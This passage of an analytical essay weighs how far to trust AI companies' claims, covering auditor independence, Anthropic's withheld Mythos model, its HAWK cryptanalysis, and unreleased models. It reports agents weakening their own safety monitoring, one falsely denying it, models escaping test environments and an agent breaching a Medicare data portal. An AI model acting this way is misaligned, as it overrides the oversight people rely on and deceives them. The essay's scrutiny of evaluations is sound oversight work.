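Desai would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but anyone can check her main point by reading the agreement and looking for the missing definitions. A second auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and argues that rules would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Such undercutting seems a real danger, because a company that needs only a signature has little reason to pay for a more thorough inspection.

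Even with good rules, auditors would need good methods. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. These auditors will also be looking at safety, so if one reports in 2027 that a company's controls work well, that won't make the company's claims about drug discovery or mathematics any more believable.

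### Do testers who need access go easy on companies?

A tester that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

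Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weak on independence, because a bank can't remove examiners whose findings it dislikes.

Money can create the same pressure. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially. Yet one evaluator it has chosen, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but readers of its evaluation should know about the partnership. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and so has interests of its own.

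There is some evidence that METR doesn't just say what Anthropic would like. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the two versions differed in tone. But Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

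A tester that publishes one criticism may have withheld others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that a good tester would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the tester reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to about 5%. If it withholds half of what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%. Withholding doesn't make a critical report less convincing, and the report may be more convincing because the tester took a risk by publishing it. Readers who worry about a tester's dependence therefore have reason to discount its praise, but not its criticism.

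Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are hired and paid makes a large difference to how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model. Still, under the White House agreement AI companies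 will choose their own auditors, as the factories used to.

AI companies could set up a central fund of this kind themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for that authority, but most must belong to it to do business with the public, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave at any time would have much less power over them.

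Testers could avoid this problem by using only models on public sale, but they would miss a great deal. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that AI agents are hard to predict because they choose their own strategies and don't behave the same way every time. It also notes that companies give testers early access voluntarily. Apollo Research would benefit from more access, but OpenAI, which has to grant that access, agrees that testing has become harder. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots that answer one user's question at a time.

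Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that testers' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests also offer some protection against testers going easy on a company. If METR and a second team ran the same test on the same model, and METR's report was noticeably more favorable, readers would have a reason to ask why.

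Some of Anthropic's critics want stronger government regulation instead. A legal right of access would remove the threat that a company will shut testers out, which no rule about fees or friendships can do. It would work only if the government could hire people who understand the models, and many of those people now work for the companies or have friends who do.

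## When a company says its own model is dangerous

AI companies also publish claims that seem to hurt them. They report that a model could help people break into computers, that it got out of a test environment, or that it isn't safe to sell yet. These claims may deserve more trust than ordinary boasts, but some may just be another way to boast about the model's abilities.

### Why an admission might deserve extra trust

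People tend to believe a seller who points out a fault in his own goods. Similarly, when a witness can't testify, US courts may accept his earlier statement if it was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

For an AI company, the argument needs four premises:

1. The company is in a position to know whether the statement is true.
2. The statement will hurt the company if people believe it.
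3. The company gains nothing from the statement that makes up for the harm.
4. The company understood this when it made the statement.

If all four hold, a company would rarely make the statement unless it were true, so the statement is strong evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the third premise. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and a company with such a model would say so 60% of the time. If warnings only harm the company that issues them, a company with a safe model might issue one 3% of the time, and a warning should raise the reader's belief from 10% to 69%. But if warnings also attract customers, companies with safe models might issue them 30% of the time, and a warning should raise the reader's belief to only 18%.

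The third premise is often doubtful, because a dangerous model is usually also a powerful one. A model that can break into software can find the holes in a customer's software before a criminal does. A warning can also protect a company from lawsuits, because investors who bought shares despite it can hardly claim later that they weren't told of the risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

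The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) points out that both companies called for ways to slow AI development in June, around the time they filed confidentially to sell shares. It says they may be sincere and want rules that would bind their competitors too. On its less charitable reading, the companies give up nothing by making such calls, which serve as "reputational insurance". That is slightly overstated, since they might get the regulation they asked for, but they certainly give up less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

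What the company admits also matters. "Our model can do harmful things" makes the product look capable. "We couldn't control it" is much less flattering, because few customers want to buy a program that ignores instructions. Admissions are therefore more credible when they concern failures of control.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare. A small group of organisations, including Amazon Web Services, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

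Critics saw this as a publicity campaign. Anthropic drew worldwide attention to a product that hardly anyone could use, and eight weeks later it filed for its share sale. Perhaps the model wasn't ready, and calling it "too dangerous to release" made an ordinary delay sound impressive. OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

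Anthropic's defenders replied that a company earns very little from a model it doesn't sell, so withholding one is an expensive way to advertise. That is a good reply, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much withholding the model cost. If the model wasn't ready, or if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve it to everyone, the company gave up little. Anthropic also kept using the model itself.

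Anthropic restricted this class of model for two months, then released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a safer version of a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got a separate model, Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. So Anthropic kept restricting the ability it had warned about while selling access to the rest of the model's abilities. A sincere company would do that, but a company that had exaggerated the danger might also do it to avoid embarrassment.

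Outside tests can be better evidence about the model than arguments about the company's motives. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security puzzles, a kind no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

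Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version did better in May, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results make it very hard to argue that Anthropic invented the model's abilities, but they don't show that the model was too dangerous to release. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Anthropic's own figures need similar care. In one of the company's tests, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, but it nearly always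 relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already repaired. Without those two, it fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

The decision to withhold the model also depended on who would have used it and how quickly other companies could fix their software, and tests of the model can't measure either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified. That seems reasonable given the test results, even if the company also welcomed the publicity.

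### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic made another claim about the same model, and outsiders could check this one much more thoroughly. It concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method for confirming who sent a message. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and nobody had deployed it.

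Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The researcher wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

| Version of HAWK | Estimated work to recover a key, before | After |
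|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for researchers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions meant for real use, are still far too hard to break. Anthropic wrote that the attack "effectively" cuts HAWK's key strength in half, but by its own estimates the exponents fall by 28% to 41%. The attack does roughly halve the size of the hardest mathematical problem involved, so the wording is loose but the result is sound.

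Anthropic published *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, a paper by two of its staff (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), along with code that carries out the attack on the practice version. The code should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). It then signs a message with the recovered key, and NIST's reference program checks the signature. Anyone with a similar server can make a new key and see whether the attack recovers it.

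Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so they had weeks to check it before they confirmed it and withdrew their scheme on 29 July. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists HAWK as withdrawn. The withdrawal is an admission against interest, and it is more convincing than most company warnings because the designers had worked on HAWK for years and had little to gain by agreeing that it had a serious flaw.

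The designers were more reserved about what the attack shows about AI. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of them, Léo Ducas, as saying that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. Daan van Gent, who had worked on possible attacks, believes only "one modest step" was missing. A person reached similar results later that week. Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells security assessments, reports that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to draft a weaker attack 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. If several people and models were close, the result is more reason to worry about what AI can do to cryptography, even though it makes Claude look less exceptional.

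Some cryptographers were more impressed. In June, Cong Ling and his colleagues had proposed their own attack on HAWK, based on untested assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days building that attack with AI help and finding that one of the assumptions seemed to fail. After Anthropic's result, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", which was probably unpleasant for him to say given his own work on the problem.

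Anthropic also announced that Mythos Preview had made an attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. This result is harder to check because even the faster attack needs far too much data for anyone to carry out. Anthropic instead tested its parts and calculated the total. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Outsiders have less reason to be sure of the AES speedup than of the HAWK attack, though both came from the same model and company.

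### Stronger models that outsiders can't test

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale. She wrote that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that internal tests had shown them to be difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

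There is good public evidence that stronger unreleased models exist. One of them, a research version of Claude, helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

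Much less public evidence supports the claim that nobody can control the strongest models. Some unreleased models have escaped from tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens or whether better safeguards would prevent it. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and several of them may have heard about the same test in the same meeting.

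Some of the employees were accusing their employers and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, so this also isn't quite an admission by the companies. The employees may have had more to lose than to gain by talking, which makes them more credible. But if they own shares, news of astonishing unreleased models might help them as easily as hurt them.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. Both replies are compatible with Mills's account, but outsiders can't test either one.

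A company can still benefit from a model it keeps off the market. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, so it may lose less than it seems by withholding the model from customers. The employees may still be right about the danger. To let outsiders check, the companies could have an outside evaluator repeat the internal tests and publish the results.

### OpenAI's published incidents

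OpenAI has admitted many failures to control its agents. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, but it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, which a company would be unlikely to say as advertising.

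Outside testers have seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

An admission deserves extra trust only if the company could have kept quiet. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden it for long. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the agents that weakened its monitoring. A company also risks less by admitting a problem once a competitor has admitted one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer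 systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, so they gave something up whatever their motives.

Without a count of all the tasks, the list of 19 cases can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so the company with the longest list isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

The dates of an incident and its disclosure also matter. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may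 have known and waited, which would be a failure of candour.

Anyone who took the absence of bad news in July to mean that nothing had happened was wrong. A list of incidents should therefore give four dates for each one: when it happened, when the company noticed, when it told the people affected and when it told the public. A delay before the public announcement can be proper. Anthropic waited about a month to publish the HAWK attack, but HAWK's designers knew about it during that time. The Australian government, by contrast, did not know over the summer that anything had happened to its portal.

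### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A warning is informative only if it could turn out to be false. For example, anyone with the right server can test the claim "This code recovers a HAWK-256 key in about four hours." A warning like "This model may change the world in frightening ways" is untestable and would suit almost any product launch.

A warning is also more believable if the company gives something up because of it. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was hoping to sell shares at the time. By the start of September it was planning a broad release, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).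 A delay of a few weeks is a real but modest sacrifice. It also matters whether the company stopped using the model itself or only stopped selling it.

If a company calls every new model dangerous, its warnings don't show which ones pose more risk, so it helps to know when the company has called a risk manageable. During the same weeks in August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Some people will find that too relaxed, but it shows that Anthropic doesn't warn of danger at every opportunity.

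Unflattering details also make a warning more informative, especially details about the company's own mistakes. A promotional warning tends to describe an astonishing model and a responsible company. In a more informative one, the company might disclose that the model escaped because an engineer set up the test badly, that nobody noticed for three days, and that it has given the logs to an outside evaluator.
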